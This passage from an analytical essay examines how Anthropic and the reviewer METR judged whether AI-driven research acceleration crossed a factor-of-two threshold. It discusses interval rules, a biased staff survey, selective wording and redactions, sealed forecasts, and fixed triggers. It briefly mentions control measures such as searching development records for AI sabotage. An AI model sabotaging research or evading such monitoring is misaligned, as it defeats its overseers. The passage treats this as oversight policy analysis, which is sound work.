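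| 10 November | Anthropic, securities filing | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models |

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. "Plausibly" was also a careful choice, because most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then, as Zinner notes. Cotra read METR's public assessment in November and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

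The last two Anthropic statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's expected progress. It makes sense to let an early warning rest on expectations, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation against a chart, and Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name any future models or give a size or date for the expected acceleration.

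### When the interval includes the threshold

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we take the interval at face value and treat 1.9 as the midpoint of METR's beliefs, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Whether Anthropic has "crossed the threshold" then depends mostly on who has to prove what. The table shows three possible rules, assuming measurements about as precise as METR's:

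| Declare the threshold crossed if | Estimate needed | True ratio that triggers the rule 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| The best estimate is above 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Any part of the interval is above 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Under the strictest rule, a developer could triple its pace and still have a fair chance of not triggering a warning, despite the nominal threshold of two. The loosest rule requires the developer to show that it is below the threshold, and METR's estimate would trigger a warning under this rule. It would also trigger a warning more than half the time if the true ratio were only 1.5.

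The cost rule helps to choose between them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that reaching the automated-research threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the company describes as "no hard commitments". The plans include keeping records of all critical AI development and searching them for signs of sabotage, doing ambitious security research and testing models' alignment more systematically. Starting this work a few months too early would waste some money and staff time. If that does a tenth as much harm as starting too late, Anthropic should begin once the probability of a doubling exceeds 9%. On that reasoning, "plausible" was enough to justify starting in August, whether the ratio was 1.97 or 2.0.

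A developer's C may be much higher than everyone else's. The announcement could alarm investors, invite regulation or push rivals to go faster, which would hurt the company but not necessarily the public. This is a good reason for someone else to set the threshold, or at least to judge when a developer has reached it.

### Who chooses the analysis

The developer usually decides which evidence counts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its case about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer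 as someone who put it at zero. Under the cost rule, a 50% cut-off is right only if missing a dangerous capability is no worse than a false alarm.

Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers but didn't contact the people whose answers implied low risk, which can only push the result toward low risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Staff could see from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help rule the threshold in or out, and one table included questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

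METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It thought Anthropic's evidence alone would not have been enough. It recommended letting staff give any percentage and tracking measures that change before benchmark scores do, such as algorithmic efficiency.

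Choosing among reasonable analyses can affect the result as much as a badly worded question. METR's alternative versions of the AECI gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true ratio is 2 and a developer runs five independent analyses, each with an error like METR's, the lowest estimate will average about 1.7, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will be below 2. Real analyses share data, so the effect would be smaller, but a developer could still report an estimate below the threshold without falsifying anything.

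Developers can also choose how to word a result. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor overall. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing a probability, such as a 40% chance that the factor was above 2, would have avoided the dispute.

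### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's access has improved. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. By November, METR had full control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could only remove non-public information. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

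The delay is also a problem. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's view of them appeared 113 days later. At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic's models gain about eight AECI points in that time, which is more than Mythos Preview's original lead over the trend. Mowshowitz adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an external review of these reports but had not requested one for the August report.

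Some checks don't require developers to publish their legitimate secrets. A developer could give a reviewer its forecasts for the next three models in a sealed file and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of that file. Once the models came out, the reviewer could open the file, use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it, and score the forecasts. This would make a threshold "met by expectation" testable within months.

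### Fixed triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger is a measure, a threshold and a response, all chosen in advance. Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour such triggers even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss it. He expects labs to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger justification for changing them when a decision is pending.

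Another reason to keep the rule for raising an alarm fixed is that nobody can calculate how often an alarm is right if the rule changes. If staff decide whether each result is alarming only after seeing it, the method has no known false-alarm rate, and even an excellent record could be luck.

The argument for relying on judgement is that measures stop working. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. For example, its unreleased "Model 2" was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had previously solved, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trigger tied to the AECI alone would have missed much of what made the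 model useful for research.

Each argument is right about a different kind of error, so a policy can use fixed rules and judgement where each is stronger. The fixed rule should start the low-effort response automatically. Staff should be free to raise an alarm that the rule missed, but they should have to give written reasons to an outside reviewer before cancelling one. Decisions as disruptive as halting training should rest on judgement about what the second-stage evaluation found, and the probability required to act should be agreed beforehand.

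Under a rule that triggers when any part of the interval is above 2, Anthropic would have had to start its extra monitoring and security work by August, nearly three months before it declared the threshold met. Its private estimate was just below 2, so any realistic interval would have included the threshold. The same rule would have made some developers with much smaller accelerations follow the same procedure unnecessarily, which is acceptable only as long as the procedure requires few resources.
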